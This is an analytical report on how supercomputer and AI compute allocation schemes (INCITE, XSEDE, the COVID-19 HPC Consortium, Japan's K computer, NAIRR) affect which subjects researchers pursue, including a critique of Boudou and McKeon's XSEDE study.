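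The department's priorities have gained time that directors used to allocate. In 2021, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, or OLCF, split its hours roughly 60/20/20 between INCITE, ALCC and its director. Martin (2024), in *ALCF Update*, gave the same split for Argonne. By 2025, Oak Ridge's split was 60/30/10, according to Shankar (2025) in *Welcome*. On Frontier, the 10 percentage points that moved from the director to ALCC amount to about 6 million node-hours a year, or seven average INCITE awards. (A node-hour is an hour's use of one of the machine's units, which each hold four graphics processors on Frontier.) ALCC's share can vary by machine, and its latest call offered 10 to 30 per cent of each, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

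This shift could affect newcomers most, because INCITE applicants have to show that their programs run well on a very large machine, and many use a small award from a director to adapt and test them. *Learning to Scale the Summit*, by Joubert, Messer and colleagues, examines 662 project-years (one project running for one year) on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. Directors' projects made up 352 of them, although the directors had only a fifth of the hours.

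INCITE also reserves 10 per cent of "allocatable time" for researchers within ten years of their doctorates who have never led an INCITE project. In 2026 they received 16 per cent of INCITE's hours. If the rule means 10 per cent of INCITE's hours, they received well over the minimum and the set-aside may have changed little, like the European minimum on Webb. If it means 10 per cent of the whole machine, of which INCITE allocates 60 per cent, they received 9.6 per cent, and the managers may have had to favour them to get that close. On each machine, these researchers won a smaller share of the time than they had requested.

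### The growth of AI projects

INCITE now invites AI projects alongside traditional simulations, and can send them to a separate data and AI panel for additional review. Joubert and colleagues read project proposals to estimate how many teams on Summit used AI. They counted a project only if its team had deliberately chosen AI and written this down. The share of INCITE projects that met this test rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent by about 2022, when another 28 per cent planned to use AI, were exploring it, or had some indirect or past connection with it.

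The researchers looked only at projects that had won time, so their figures can't show whether more teams proposed AI projects or reviewers became keener on them. AI was also spreading through computational science generally. *AI for Science at NERSC* (Harrington, 2024) reports that the number of deep-learning users at NERSC, another of the department's computing centres, had grown twentyfold since 2017. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found that about 16 per cent of supercomputing papers used some AI by 2024. INCITE had a higher share about two years earlier, which might reflect its invitation. But Oak Ridge had also designed Summit partly for AI, and INCITE's share is based on proposals, which may include planned AI work that didn't succeed and so never appeared in a paper.

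Most of this growth probably came from researchers who stayed in the same subjects. The most common use of AI on Summit was to replace one part of a larger simulation, such as the radiation calculation in a climate model. A team that does this is still studying the climate. The 2026 awards suggest that some projects now give AI a larger role. Five of the ten projects that INCITE highlighted centre on AI or use it prominently, including one to build AI models for materials research, though press officers presumably chose the ten to interest the public.

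Joubert and colleagues also noticed that ALCC projects tended to use established software and methods, which they attributed to ALCC's support for specific aims of researchers whom the department already funds. They considered INCITE more adaptable to new communities. If they are right, new methods entered more easily through open competition than through a quota for official priorities. The contrast is imperfect, since many of the few ALCC projects in 2019–20 used AI.

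Europe has gone further by creating access routes specifically for AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that runs shared European supercomputers, has one for scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects (EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*). Other companies apply through an industrial track with three levels of access. The Fast Lane level offers experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 70 GPUs for a month (EXCELLERAT's *Open calls and funding*). The average INCITE award on Frontier in 2026 was about 3.3 million GPU-hours, although the chips differ.

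EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories" and 13 associated centres, which offer free support to small companies (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). EuroHPC warns applicants that high demand may limit time on some parts of its machines. This demand suggests that the hours are being used, but users may simply have moved from commercial clouds to free machines. A scientist who wants time on a crowded machine also has some reason to add AI to an existing project. It is early to judge how EuroHPC will handle such cases, because the bureau of its new Access Resource Committee first met on 18 September 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *News*).

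### Five fields in Japan

Japan set priorities by subject. Its K computer had to be justified in public from the start. Okaya (2021) recalls in *From K to Fugaku* that, during an open review of government spending in 2009, the project was asked why Japan's computer could not be the world's second fastest. The K computer became the fastest in June 2011.

The K computer's planners specified five strategic fields, including life science and drug development, natural disasters such as earthquakes and tsunamis, manufacturing, and the study of the universe and elementary particles. Hirao (2012) writes in *Japan's K computer Project* that the aim in every field was to reach a world-class level and then surpass it. Lead institutions took responsibility for the fields, with the national research institute RIKEN leading life science (Fujitsu's *Five Strategic Fields*). A consortium launched in fiscal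 2010 helped oversee the wider national computing network built around K.

Much of the preparation concerned software. K had about a million processing cores, and ordinary programs could not use them well. Itoh's *Application Software and Usage* describes two "grand challenge" projects, in nanoscience and life science, to write programs that later users could run on demand. Such programs may affect a field for longer than a year's quota of hours does, because groups that can use them don't have to write their own.

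The five fields were so broad that they may have excluded little research. INCITE has no subject quotas, yet the past successes its managers cite come from astrophysics, biology, earth science, chemistry and engineering, which is nearly the same list. Testing whether the fields changed Japanese research would require narrower categories, such as earthquake simulation within earth science, and a comparison of the same groups' work before and after they received time on K.

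MEXT's *中間評価票（案）* (2020), the science ministry's draft interim evaluation of the national network, places the network under a policy of meeting diverse computing needs and contributing to science, industrial competitiveness and a safe society. A computing centre could meet all of these goals without any researcher changing subject.

K shut down in August 2019. Planners named nine priority areas for its successor, Fugaku, and used them to develop target applications (Matsuoka, 2021, *Fugaku Update*). Engineers and scientists then developed the hardware and programs together, so the priorities could influence the machine itself before there were any hours to allocate. Fugaku's designers also made it easier for outsiders to bring their own programs by replacing K's type of processor, which was not popular internationally, with one from the same family as those in smartphones.

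### A pool for one disease

In early March 2020, several organisations separately offered computing time for research on COVID-19. The US National Science Foundation opened its supercomputers to such work on 5 March, and Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits. IBM proposed combining these offers, and within about a week it had formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium with government agencies, universities and other companies. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) give the organisers' own account in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*.

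Members agreed to a statement, rather than a formal contract, that they would provide computers and expertise free, at their own risk and without trying to influence one another. The White House announced the consortium on 22 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March. By comparison, INCITE's applicants for 2026 waited five months for a decision.

The organisers moved so fast because they borrowed a system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for academic supercomputers. One group of experts judged each proposal on its benefit to the COVID-19 response, its feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines, and the resources required. A second group, from the organisations supplying the computers, found a suitable machine. The host centre then approved the users, typically in a day or two.

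By November 2020, the consortium had grown to 43 members. Their machines' combined power had risen from 330 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) to 600, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). Earlier, when the total was 483 petaflops, the Department of Energy put the commercial cost of these resources at more than $1 billion.

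These totals describe the machines that members could draw on. The time members gave was much smaller, at least at Oak Ridge, where ALCC and the director allocated just over a million hours on Summit to the consortium in 2021. If these were node-hours, the allocation was about 2.5 per cent of the 40 million that Summit's 4,600 nodes could supply in a year. The consortium had no shared accounting system, so its organisers lacked data on the total time that projects used.

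*COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* (Thomas, 2021) reports that the consortium had supported more than 115 projects in 17 countries by late 2021. These projects had produced over 70 papers, datasets and other results. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious, and two of the team's compounds had entered clinical trials. A group at Duke University simulated airflow through a ventilator shared between patients and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation from US regulators.

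Brase and colleagues describe the near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". Projects on the virus and on possible drugs did well, but those closest to patients were less successful. The organisers suggest this was because medical groups had less experience with supercomputers, patient data were hard to obtain, and the consortium had too few links with front-line medicine. They regret not working earlier with the US health and emergency agencies. The consortium also lacked formal agreements between its public and private members, so it could support only open, publishable work, and companies could not use its computing time for confidential drug research.

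### Did the consortium change anyone's subject?

The virus was new, so every project was a change of subject in a narrow sense. It is harder to establish whether the consortium brought in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. The pandemic would have drawn many scientists to the virus even without free computing, and several other offers of computing time already existed.

The timing of proposals suggests it mainly served groups that were ready. Fifty proposals arrived in the first three weeks and another 50 in the next three or four. The second hundred took until well into 2021 or later. A team that applied within days had probably already chosen its project, or only needed to apply an existing method to a new target. The organisers confirm that basic scientists and drug developers responded first because they already knew how to use supercomputers. The selection criteria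 also favoured experience with the machines.

There is some evidence on the other side. Brase and colleagues say the consortium established new groups of computing users, and that patient-care projects became more common as medical teams developed suitable methods and larger datasets. A Utah State University project used detailed simulations of turbulence to study how droplets spread in classrooms, which looks like a new application of fluid dynamics. These examples don't show what the teams would have done without the consortium, or whether they went back to their old subjects afterwards.

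The unsuccessful applicants' later work could help show what the reserved hours achieved. The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported roughly half. If most rejected teams published similar COVID-19 research using other machines, the pool added little beyond convenience and speed. If they dropped the subject, access mattered more, although some would have had weaker ideas to begin with. A fair comparison would focus on accepted and rejected proposals that reviewers judged nearly equal.

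In its later phase, the consortium tried to change the mix of proposals by asking for projects that could have an effect within six months, such as studies that used hospital records to understand how patients responded to the virus. This was a more direct attempt to steer research than the original open call, but medical researchers still needed data and expertise as well as computer time.

### A standing reserve

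The organisers then argued for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which the White House science office had outlined in October 2021, so that the US could do this again without starting from scratch. They compared it to the US Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the government can call on for ships and aircraft in an emergency.

Under the proposal, public and private centres would agree in advance to supply computers and experts, and could be reimbursed. They would hold regular exercises, and the review system would be ready before a crisis. The NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* adds that data, data-sharing agreements and programs should also be in place beforehand. Most of this could be done without keeping a machine idle, but other users would have to wait during an emergency.

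Directors in the US system now have less computing time to give to such an emergency than they had in 2020, because their share at Oak Ridge has halved. The larger ALCC share could make up for this, since the department chooses those priorities itself. But it awards most ALCC time through a yearly call, and award holders would have reason to object if it took their hours back.

### Unused hours and full machines

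Reserved computing hours, like telescope hours, are lost if nobody uses them in time. Suppose a centre sets aside 20 million hours for a priority subject, and the chosen teams use only 8 million in the first half of the year. To use the remaining 12 million, they would have to run 50 per cent more work in the second half. If they can't, the centre can leave the processors idle or give the time to someone else. Giving it away keeps the machine busy but leaves less for the priority subject. It also hurts teams that start slowly, which may be the newcomers the sponsor hoped to attract.

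The time a supercomputer delivers can differ from its nominal split, as it did on Argonne's Polaris. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) reports that in 2024 Polaris delivered 2.56 million node-hours to INCITE projects, 0.60 million to ALCC and 0.97 million to directors' projects. That is 62, 15 and 23 per cent, against Argonne's stated policy of 60, 20 and 20. ALCC, which serves the department's priorities, thus received about a quarter less than its nominal share. ALCC researchers may have been slow to use their hours, or the programme may have awarded less than its share of Polaris, as its rules allow.

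Centres can reduce the problem by holding back some computing time. NERSC distributes most of its resources before the year begins and awards more during the year while any remain. ALCC's year also starts midway through INCITE's, so the two programmes' new projects begin at different times.

Another remedy is to prepare users. Before its Aurora supercomputer opened in January 2025, Argonne gave 19 early projects six years of access to unfinished software and test hardware. The paper *Aurora* (2025) reports that people or programs from these projects appeared in 15 of the machine's first 34 INCITE projects. Argonne had picked strong teams, so some would have won time anyway, but they were at least ready to run. Argonne now offers scientists who want to use AI at large scale a similar start, including computer time, staff help and a centre-funded postdoctoral researcher, according to insideHPC's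 *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026). This addresses the lack of experience that held back medical teams in 2020.

The usual measure of success is utilisation:

utilisation = hours used ÷ hours available

ALCF reported 94.7 per cent utilisation for Polaris in 2024 and called the performance exceptional. High utilisation shows that a centre isn't wasting an expensive machine, but it doesn't show whose work the machine ran. In the example above, suppose the priority teams use only 10 million of their 20 million hours by the end of the year and other users take the rest. Utilisation is the same as if the priority teams had used all 20 million.

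A very full machine also makes urgent work harder to fit in. In the simplest queue model, where jobs arrive at random and run one at a time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is utilisation. At 80 per cent utilisation the average wait is about four job lengths, and at 94.7 per cent it is about 18. Supercomputers run many jobs at once, so real waits are shorter, but they still rise steeply as the machine fills. A centre that promises quick access for a priority subject has to let those jobs jump the queue or accept lower utilisation.

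Oak Ridge's assessments also report "capability" use, meaning work that needs a large part of the machine at once (ORNL). This measure suits a computer built for problems too large to run elsewhere, but a new field may need thousands of small experiments before it has a large one worth running. A centre could show whether a reserve had brought in new people by publishing how many of the hours went to teams that had never used the machine. INCITE already collects part of this information because it has to check whether its early-career applicants have led a project before.

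## Does more machine time change what a researcher studies?

Facility records are rarely enough to answer this question, because committees give more time to stronger teams, which might have published more and tried bolder subjects anyway. Knepper and Börner (2016), in *Comparing the Consumption of CPU Hours with Scientific Output*, compared 5.4 billion processor-hours on US academic supercomputers with the publications of 2,691 institutions and teams. This kind of comparison can show whether heavy users publish more, but not whether the hours were the reason.

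A proper experiment would randomly give similar projects different amounts of machine time. No facility is likely to do that on purpose, but one American network came close in how it handled shortages. In the working paper *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) used the network's records to study what researchers did when they got more or less of the time they needed.

### How the network cut everyone's hours

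The network was XSEDE, the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment, which the NSF funded. It gave researchers at US institutions time on supercomputers around the country until 2022, when the ACCESS programme replaced it.

Research teams could apply every quarter. According to *Allocations Practices and Procedures* (XSEDE, 2019), a team that applied by 15 January heard the result in mid-March and could start on 1 April. XSEDE received 200 to 250 requests each quarter and had a review committee of about 60 computational scientists. The whole committee discussed requests for 10 million core-hours or more (a core-hour is one hour on one processing core), while two staff members dealt with each request below about 1 million.

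In the first stage, reviewers estimated how many hours each project needed. The *Reviewer Manual* (XSEDE, 2019) told them not to judge the science again if a national agency or foundation had reviewed it and was already funding it. They considered whether the methods suited the question, whether the planned calculations would answer it, and whether the team would use the machine efficiently. They were supposed to ignore how many hours the network had available. About 70 per cent of projects got through, and most of the others succeeded in a later quarter.

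In the second stage, staff made the recommendations fit the supply. They first moved some projects from crowded machines to similar ones with more room. If the total was still too high, they reduced the recommendations with a formula. Leaving out a small adjustment that cut large awards more than small ones, it was:

award = (1 − G) × (N + F × O)

N was the part of the recommendation based on NSF funding, and O was the part based on other funding. In a severe shortage, F was 0.5, which halved O. G was the general cut, and staff used a spreadsheet to find the value of G that made the awards add up to the hours available.

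If reviewers recommend a million hours for a project that NSF funds entirely, the project gets 600,000 hours in a busy quarter with G at 0.4 and 900,000 in a quiet quarter with G at 0.1. A project of the same size with no NSF money would get only 300,000 in the busy quarter.

The grants that Boudou and McKeon studied requested 61.5 million hours on average. Reviewers recommended 41.7 million, and the teams received 35.7 million because machine time was short. The reviewers' cut was about three times as large as the shortage cut. But the shortage cut is more useful for studying how machine time affects research, because it depended much less on what reviewers thought of the project. It also varied widely. At least a quarter of the grants lost nothing at this stage, and about a tenth received 59 per cent or less of what reviewers had recommended.

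### Why the cut resembles chance

Suppose two materials science projects each need a million hours and have only NSF funding. One team applies in a busy quarter and the other in a quiet one, and the second team gets 300,000 more hours. Neither team controls how many others apply at the same time, so the difference is luck. If the second team then publishes more, or publishes on different subjects, the extra hours are a plausible cause.

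Boudou and McKeon extended this comparison to all the grants with a regression:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × share + β₂ × ln(recommended hours) + β₃ × NSF share + field and year effects + error

Here "share" is the hours a grant received divided by the hours that reviewers recommended. The coefficient β₁ measures how the outcome changes with that share. The next two terms are needed because the formula gave a smaller share to large projects and projects without NSF money, and such projects may produce different research anyway. The field and year effects limit the comparison to grants in the same field that started in the same year. This strict standard left 523 of the 711 grants in the main calculation, presumably because the others had no counterpart to be compared with.

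If the cuts were close to random, strong researchers should have done no better than weak ones at this stage. Boudou and McKeon found no relationship between the share and each lead researcher's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations. They also found no relationship between the share and how much a team had exaggerated its needs, which they estimated from the gap between request and recommendation.

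### What the extra hours brought

The outcomes come from papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that teams had reported to it. The publication database Dimensions uses software to pick out the main concepts in each paper's abstract. Boudou and McKeon used these concepts to measure how often other XSEDE researchers worked on them, when they had first appeared among XSEDE researchers, how many were new to the lead researcher, and how many each paper contained.

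They report that 10 percentage points more of the recommended hours went with about 15 per cent more papers, concepts that others studied about 5 per cent less, and about 5 per cent more concepts per paper. These percentages don't follow from their own coefficients. Because the regression uses the logarithm of each of these outcomes, the effect of 10 points is:

change = e^(0.1 × β₁) − 1

For the number of papers, β₁ is 0.902, so the change for 10 points is 9.4 per cent. Boudou and McKeon appear to have calculated the effect of 100 points, which is 146 per cent, and divided it by ten. Doing this reproduces all three of their percentages. It overstates increases and understates decreases, but doesn't affect the direction or statistical significance of any result. The table gives the effects of 10 points recalculated from the coefficients.

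| Outcome | Average paper in a grant | Paper with the lowest value | Paper with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often others studied its concepts | 6.5% less | 16% less | No clear change |
| When its concepts first appeared | No clear change | No clear change | 0.4 years later (weak evidence) |
| Share of its concepts new to the researcher | No clear change | No clear change | 1.2 percentage points more |
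| Number of concepts | 4% more | No clear change | 7% more |
| Citations, adjusted for field and year | No clear change | 6% fewer | No clear change |
| Standing of the journal | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

So a grant that would have led to six papers leads to about six and a half. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 to 15 per cent for the increase in papers, and about 1 to 12 per cent for the fall in how much others studied the concepts.

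The result on newer concepts is the weakest. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the other effects in the table are significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It also applies only to the paper in each grant with the newest concepts. Boudou and McKeon say these concepts are about four years newer for every 10 points, but their coefficient of 4.2 years is for 100 points.

### More papers or different papers?

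Several of the effects appear only in each grant's most unusual paper. Boudou and McKeon interpret this as researchers using extra hours to push their boldest work further. The effects could also arise because grants with more hours had more papers, and a larger collection tends to have more extreme members. Similarly, a single die roll averages 3.5, while the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5.

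Publishing more papers could account for part of the pattern. Each clear change at the extremes of the table makes the extreme paper more extreme. It would also explain the fall in citations for the least-cited paper, since a team that publishes more has more chances to publish something that nobody cites. Boudou and McKeon prefer to link the fall to less popular subjects, and point out that the standing of the journals didn't change. But the number of papers can't explain the whole pattern, because it should push both ends outwards. The paper with the most popular concepts in each grant didn't clearly shift towards more popular ones, and the narrowest paper didn't become clearly narrower.

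One way to separate the explanations would be to draw the same number of papers at random from each grant and compare only those. Without that comparison, the changes in the average paper are more reliable evidence, because adding more papers of the same kind would leave the average roughly unchanged. Two of these changes are significant: the average paper covered more concepts, and fewer others studied those concepts.

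Whether either is a change of subject depends on what counts as a concept, and the software extracts concepts in odd ways. In one of Boudou and McKeon's two examples, it extracted four concepts from a paper on graphene sensors with deliberate defects, and none of them mentions graphene or defects. In the other, it extracted 22 from a paper on a method for solving a type of equation, counting "parallel algorithm", "hybrid parallel algorithm" and "parallel method" separately. By this measure, the second paper is more than five times as broad as the first. A team with more computing time might run more kinds of calculation and list them in the abstract, which would make its work look broader even if it was still studying the same material.

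The measure of what is new to a researcher has a similar weakness. On average, 78 per cent of the concepts in a paper had not appeared in the researcher's work during the two years before the XSEDE grant. Very few scientists could have replaced most of their research interests in that time, so the measure must be counting small changes of target, method or wording. For the most exploratory paper in each grant, the figure was 88 per cent, and granting another 10 percentage points of the recommended hours would raise it to about 89 per cent.

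Popularity is the most convincing of the measures, but it covers only XSEDE's own users, so a topic that many laboratory scientists study could look obscure because few people had simulated it. It may also leave out the grants with the most unusual papers. The calculation for the paper with the least-studied concepts includes 397 grants, compared with 465 for the average paper. A paper would have a value of zero if nobody else had used any of its concepts, and zero has no logarithm, which may explain the missing grants.

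The study supports the fairly modest claim that researchers who got more of the machine time they needed did somewhat more research, and that a bit more of it was on topics other supercomputer users were not studying. It doesn't show that researchers switched fields.

### How random were the cuts?

Treating the cuts as chance assumes that only the recommendation, the NSF share and the general shortage affected them, but XSEDE's own procedures include some exceptions.

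Reviewers could ask staff to exempt a project from the formula. They were meant to do this only when they had already cut the project's hours so far that it could not achieve any of its aims with fewer. Staff decided each case individually. An exempt project kept all its recommended hours because of what it needed, however busy the quarter was. Exemptions hardly matter if they were rare, but Boudou and McKeon don't say how many there were.

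Reviewers also knew more about the shortage than the simple description suggests. According to an excerpt from the reviewer manual that Boudou and McKeon reproduce, XSEDE showed reviewers the total requests and the hours available at a session after they had finished their individual reviews but before the main meeting. If some reviewers then lowered their recommendations in busy quarters, the recorded share would understate the shortage. Each 10-point difference in that share would reflect a larger real difference in hours, so the estimated effects would be too large.

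Staff also handled machines with graphics processors separately from conventional ones. In a sample award letter, XSEDE tells applicants that the shortage was especially bad on these machines, so teams that needed them presumably faced deeper cuts. Those teams may have been working on newer topics than others in their field. If so, we would underestimate any effect of machine time on new topics, but the direction of the bias is harder to guess for the other outcomes.

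Renewals look like the biggest problem. Teams could ask for more time after their first award, and Boudou and McKeon combined all of a team's awards into one grant, dated by its first year. Several new machines opened in 2021, and after that teams received nearly everything reviewers recommended. For example, two grants might both start in 2018, each with recommendations totalling 10 million hours. The first team's hours are all recommended in 2018, and it receives 70 per cent of them. The second team has half its hours recommended in 2018, when it receives 70 per cent, and half in 2021, when it receives 100 per cent, so its overall share is 85 per cent. The second team has also had three more years in which to publish and come across new topics. The regression's estimate of the effect of hours would therefore include some of the effect of those extra years.

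Boudou and McKeon discuss renewals, but they expect an error in the other direction. Productive teams may win larger recommendations when they renew, and the formula cuts large recommendations more, so the best teams would get slightly lower shares. Both errors could be present. Repeating the analysis with only each team's first award would help, but few papers list the award that supported them. A simpler check would be to leave out every grant still running in 2021.

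Boudou and McKeon dropped 343 of their initial 1,063 grants because they could not match them to any publication. In 112 of these cases they could not identify the lead researcher, but in 230 the researcher had neither reported a paper to XSEDE nor acknowledged it in one. Some of those projects probably failed. If deep cuts sometimes make projects fail, the study misses the most serious harm a shortage can do. Boudou and McKeon found no significant link between a grant's share and its chance of being in the sample, but their test was too imprecise to rule one out. The confidence interval includes an increase of about 3 percentage points in that chance for every 10 points of share.

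Despite these problems, the study is far better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. Its main result, that more hours lead to more papers, is what one would expect where researchers have no good substitute for the machine. The estimated effect sizes are rough, and probably too large if the problem with renewals is serious.

### Who chose the new topics?

The formula did not take the research topic into account. XSEDE did not give extra hours to people who promised to study something unusual, and applicants could not have earned a smaller cut by describing their work differently, though NSF funding could have reduced it. The researchers therefore chose any new topics themselves.

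Boudou and McKeon offer two explanations for how this happened. In the first, a researcher with more time becomes more willing to take risks, because one failed project no longer uses up the whole award. In the second, each researcher already has a list of projects in order of priority, with the safe ones at the top, and extra hours let them get further down it without any change in their attitude to risk. Boudou and McKeon say they can't rule out the second.

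The difference between the two accounts hardly matters to a funder that just wants more unusual science, but it matters a great deal to one with a particular subject in mind. On the second account, researchers use additional hours for whatever comes next on their lists, so a funder that wants more work on a neglected question will get it only from people who already had that question on their lists. The first account isn't much more encouraging for this funder, since researchers who feel free to take risks can take them in any direction.

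The study also covers only projects that reviewers had accepted. It compares researchers who got most of what they needed with researchers who got a little more, and it has no group that got nothing. A reserve for a chosen subject is usually meant to attract people who have not yet applied, and we can't tell from the XSEDE results whether free hours would have brought them in.

XSEDE's records might still show whether access steers research. A large new graphics-processor machine would have eased the shortage for one style of computing and left the others as crowded as before. Researchers could check whether teams that had used only conventional machines began to ask for graphics processors, and whether their papers moved towards problems that suit those processors. Opening such a machine would be closer to what the sponsor of a specialised compute pool does, although the test would show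 the effect of favouring a type of machine rather than a subject.

### Fewer full awards or more partial ones?

The results do have a bearing on how any pool should share out its hours. In a second version of the regression, Boudou and McKeon used the number of hours received instead of the share. The number of papers then rises with roughly the 0.61 power of the hours:

papers ∝ hours^0.61

Suppose two projects each need a million hours, but the pool has only a million. If one project gets all the hours, it produces its full number of papers and the other produces none. If each gets half, each produces about 65 per cent of its full number, so together they produce 1.3 times as many papers. Giving everybody a little less, as XSEDE did, looks like a good way to increase output. However, half the recommended hours is a deeper cut than most of these teams experienced. Some computations are also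 useless unless they finish, which is why reviewers could grant exemptions.

The sponsor has to decide what it wants from the pool before the formula can help. If it cares more about unusual work, it has a reason to give larger shares to fewer teams. Cuts that spread the hours among more teams were also associated with more popular topics, perhaps because researchers protected their safest projects and gave up the odd ones. The study doesn't show which policy would produce more unusual papers overall, because that depends on what a second team would have done with its half of the hours.

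### When researchers can go elsewhere

More machine time should matter most to researchers who can't get it anywhere else. Boudou and McKeon interviewed one researcher who simulates how pollution and heat spread. He told them that a typical university cluster is too small for his work. Another interviewee, who reconstructs evolutionary history from genetic data, also had no alternative to XSEDE. An astronomer made the same point in a proposal requesting 476,372 hours on a single machine.

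Grant money is easier to replace than time on a unique machine. Boudou and McKeon cite a 2011 study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that winning a grant from the US National Institutes of Health had only a small positive effect on a scientist's publications and citations. This is consistent with the idea that scientists could turn to other sources of funding. In this respect, rented processors fall between a grant and a unique machine, since only well-funded AI groups can afford many of them.

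The XSEDE results may therefore apply better to AI researchers with little money than to well-funded ones. The fields also differ, since materials research had the most grants in the sample, followed by biophysics and materials engineering, and none of the 15 most common fields was a branch of computer science. Machine-learning researchers often publish faster than materials scientists and may change topics more easily, so extra hours could have a larger effect on what they study, though there is no way to tell from these data.

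### Other accidents that could be used

Helmers and Overman's comparison of Harwell with Daresbury also relied on a nearly accidental choice of site for Diamond, but it measured the amount of research done nearby, not which subjects researchers chose. Lost machine time would be a better way to test whether access changes what they study.

Bad weather can cut a team's telescope time regardless of its proposal's rank or subject, or the team's fame. Two teams might each win three nights on the same ground-based telescope, and one might lose two of them to clouds. An observatory that logs lost hours could follow both teams for five years and see whether the unlucky one applied again for the same targets, moved to archival data or gave up the subject. It would have to compare teams from the same season, since targets visible in the cloudy months lose more time. The test would also work only where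 teams have fixed nights, because scheduling by rank, as at ESO, makes the time a team gets depend partly on merit.

Stanford's X-ray users lost all their time in 1988 through no fault of their own. A historian could compare the proteins studied before and after the loss by crystallographers who depended on Stanford and by those who used Brookhaven. The groups would be small, and because everyone at Stanford lost time at once, the effect would be hard to separate from that of anything else that changed there in 1988. But the loss was far larger than any in the XSEDE records, where even the team with the deepest cut kept about 30 per cent of its recommended hours, so the comparison would show what researchers do when they lose all their time.

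## How do today's AI compute pools treat alignment research?

AI compute pools are too new for anyone to have followed their users for many years. But their calls for proposals, rules and awards can still show how much their sponsors favour alignment research.

The main public pools in the United States and Britain are the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which both support many kinds of AI work. Three smaller arrangements have been only for alignment or for AI safety more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that also offers cloud credits. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, lets researchers use its own cluster of processors. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised a share of its computing power to alignment.

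| Pool | Size | Who may use it | Stated priorities | Who decides | Support for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Over 600 research teams since 2024 | US researchers, teachers, students and start-ups | Trustworthy AI at first, now AI research and its uses generally | US agencies | Among the goals of the first call |
| AIRR | About 5,400 processors on its main machine | UK researchers, companies and public bodies | Mainly AI for science | Applicants review one another, then officials decide | Not a named priority, but the AI Security Institute has its own track |
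| Alignment Project | £27 million, and up to £5 million in cloud credits | Researchers in any country | Alignment | The Institute, with expert reviewers | 60 projects |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 processors | By late 2025, new outside users needed a particular funder's grant | AI safety | The Center's staff | All projects must concern safety |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's staff | Alignment of very powerful AI | OpenAI's executives | Reportedly 1 to 2 per cent |

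### An American call for safety research

NSF and the Department of Energy launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, which met a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI. The pilot's first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, lists its five goals:

- testing and validating AI systems
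- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them fail
- finding ways to assure that models reflect society's values and obey safety guarantees

The last goal is close to a definition of alignment research, and alignment researchers also work on testing and interpretability. However, the agencies were also willing to consider related projects in healthcare, the environment, education and other uses of AI. Like Hubble's invitation to help plan the Habitable Worlds Observatory, the call encouraged a subject without reserving a fixed amount of time for it.

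The first 35 awards were correspondingly mixed. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that they included research on language model safety and security, privacy and synthetic data. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, also mentioned permafrost monitoring, medical imaging and detecting farm pests. Twenty-seven projects received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy machines, including Summit. Panchanathan said reviewers had approved 50 projects but NSF lacked the resources to support them all. If the 50 included the 35 winners, 70 per cent of the approved projects got time.

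By 2026, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Even if all 35 of the first projects had concerned safety, they would make up less than 6 per cent of those teams. Safety is now one use among many, and NSF presents NAIRR mainly as a way to speed up discovery, train workers and keep the US competitive. It also describes NAIRR as aligned with the White House's AI Action Plan.

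Two of the five projects NSF chose to highlight in 2026 are relevant to safety, which gives a very rough idea of how common such work is. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another team, at Northeastern University, is building a service that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The other three projects concern farm pests, cancer treatment and a simulated environment in which AI systems try to untie knots.

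Two out of five is 40 per cent, but five projects are too few to give a useful estimate for 600 teams. If NSF had picked the five at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5 to 85 per cent. NSF presumably picked them to show a range of benefits, so the real uncertainty is greater. A strict reader might also count neither project as alignment research, since the first is about outside attackers and the second provides a tool with many uses.

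A better estimate would come from having two people read the description of every award, classify each one separately, and report how often they disagreed. They would also need to weight the projects by computing time. If 60 of 600 teams worked on safety but each got half as much time as each of the others, safety would account for 10 per cent of the teams but only about 5 per cent of the time.

New York State's pool, Empire AI, serves researchers at a group of institutions in the state. The state evidently values the pool, since in July 2026 it exempted Empire AI from a pause on permits for very large data centres. Columbia University's *Empire AI* describes the pool's purpose as advancing "safe, equitable, and responsible AI research for the public good". That could cover both a model for diagnosing cancer and a study of whether models deceive their users, so it is weak evidence that the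 pool favours alignment research.

### Britain's plan to shape science

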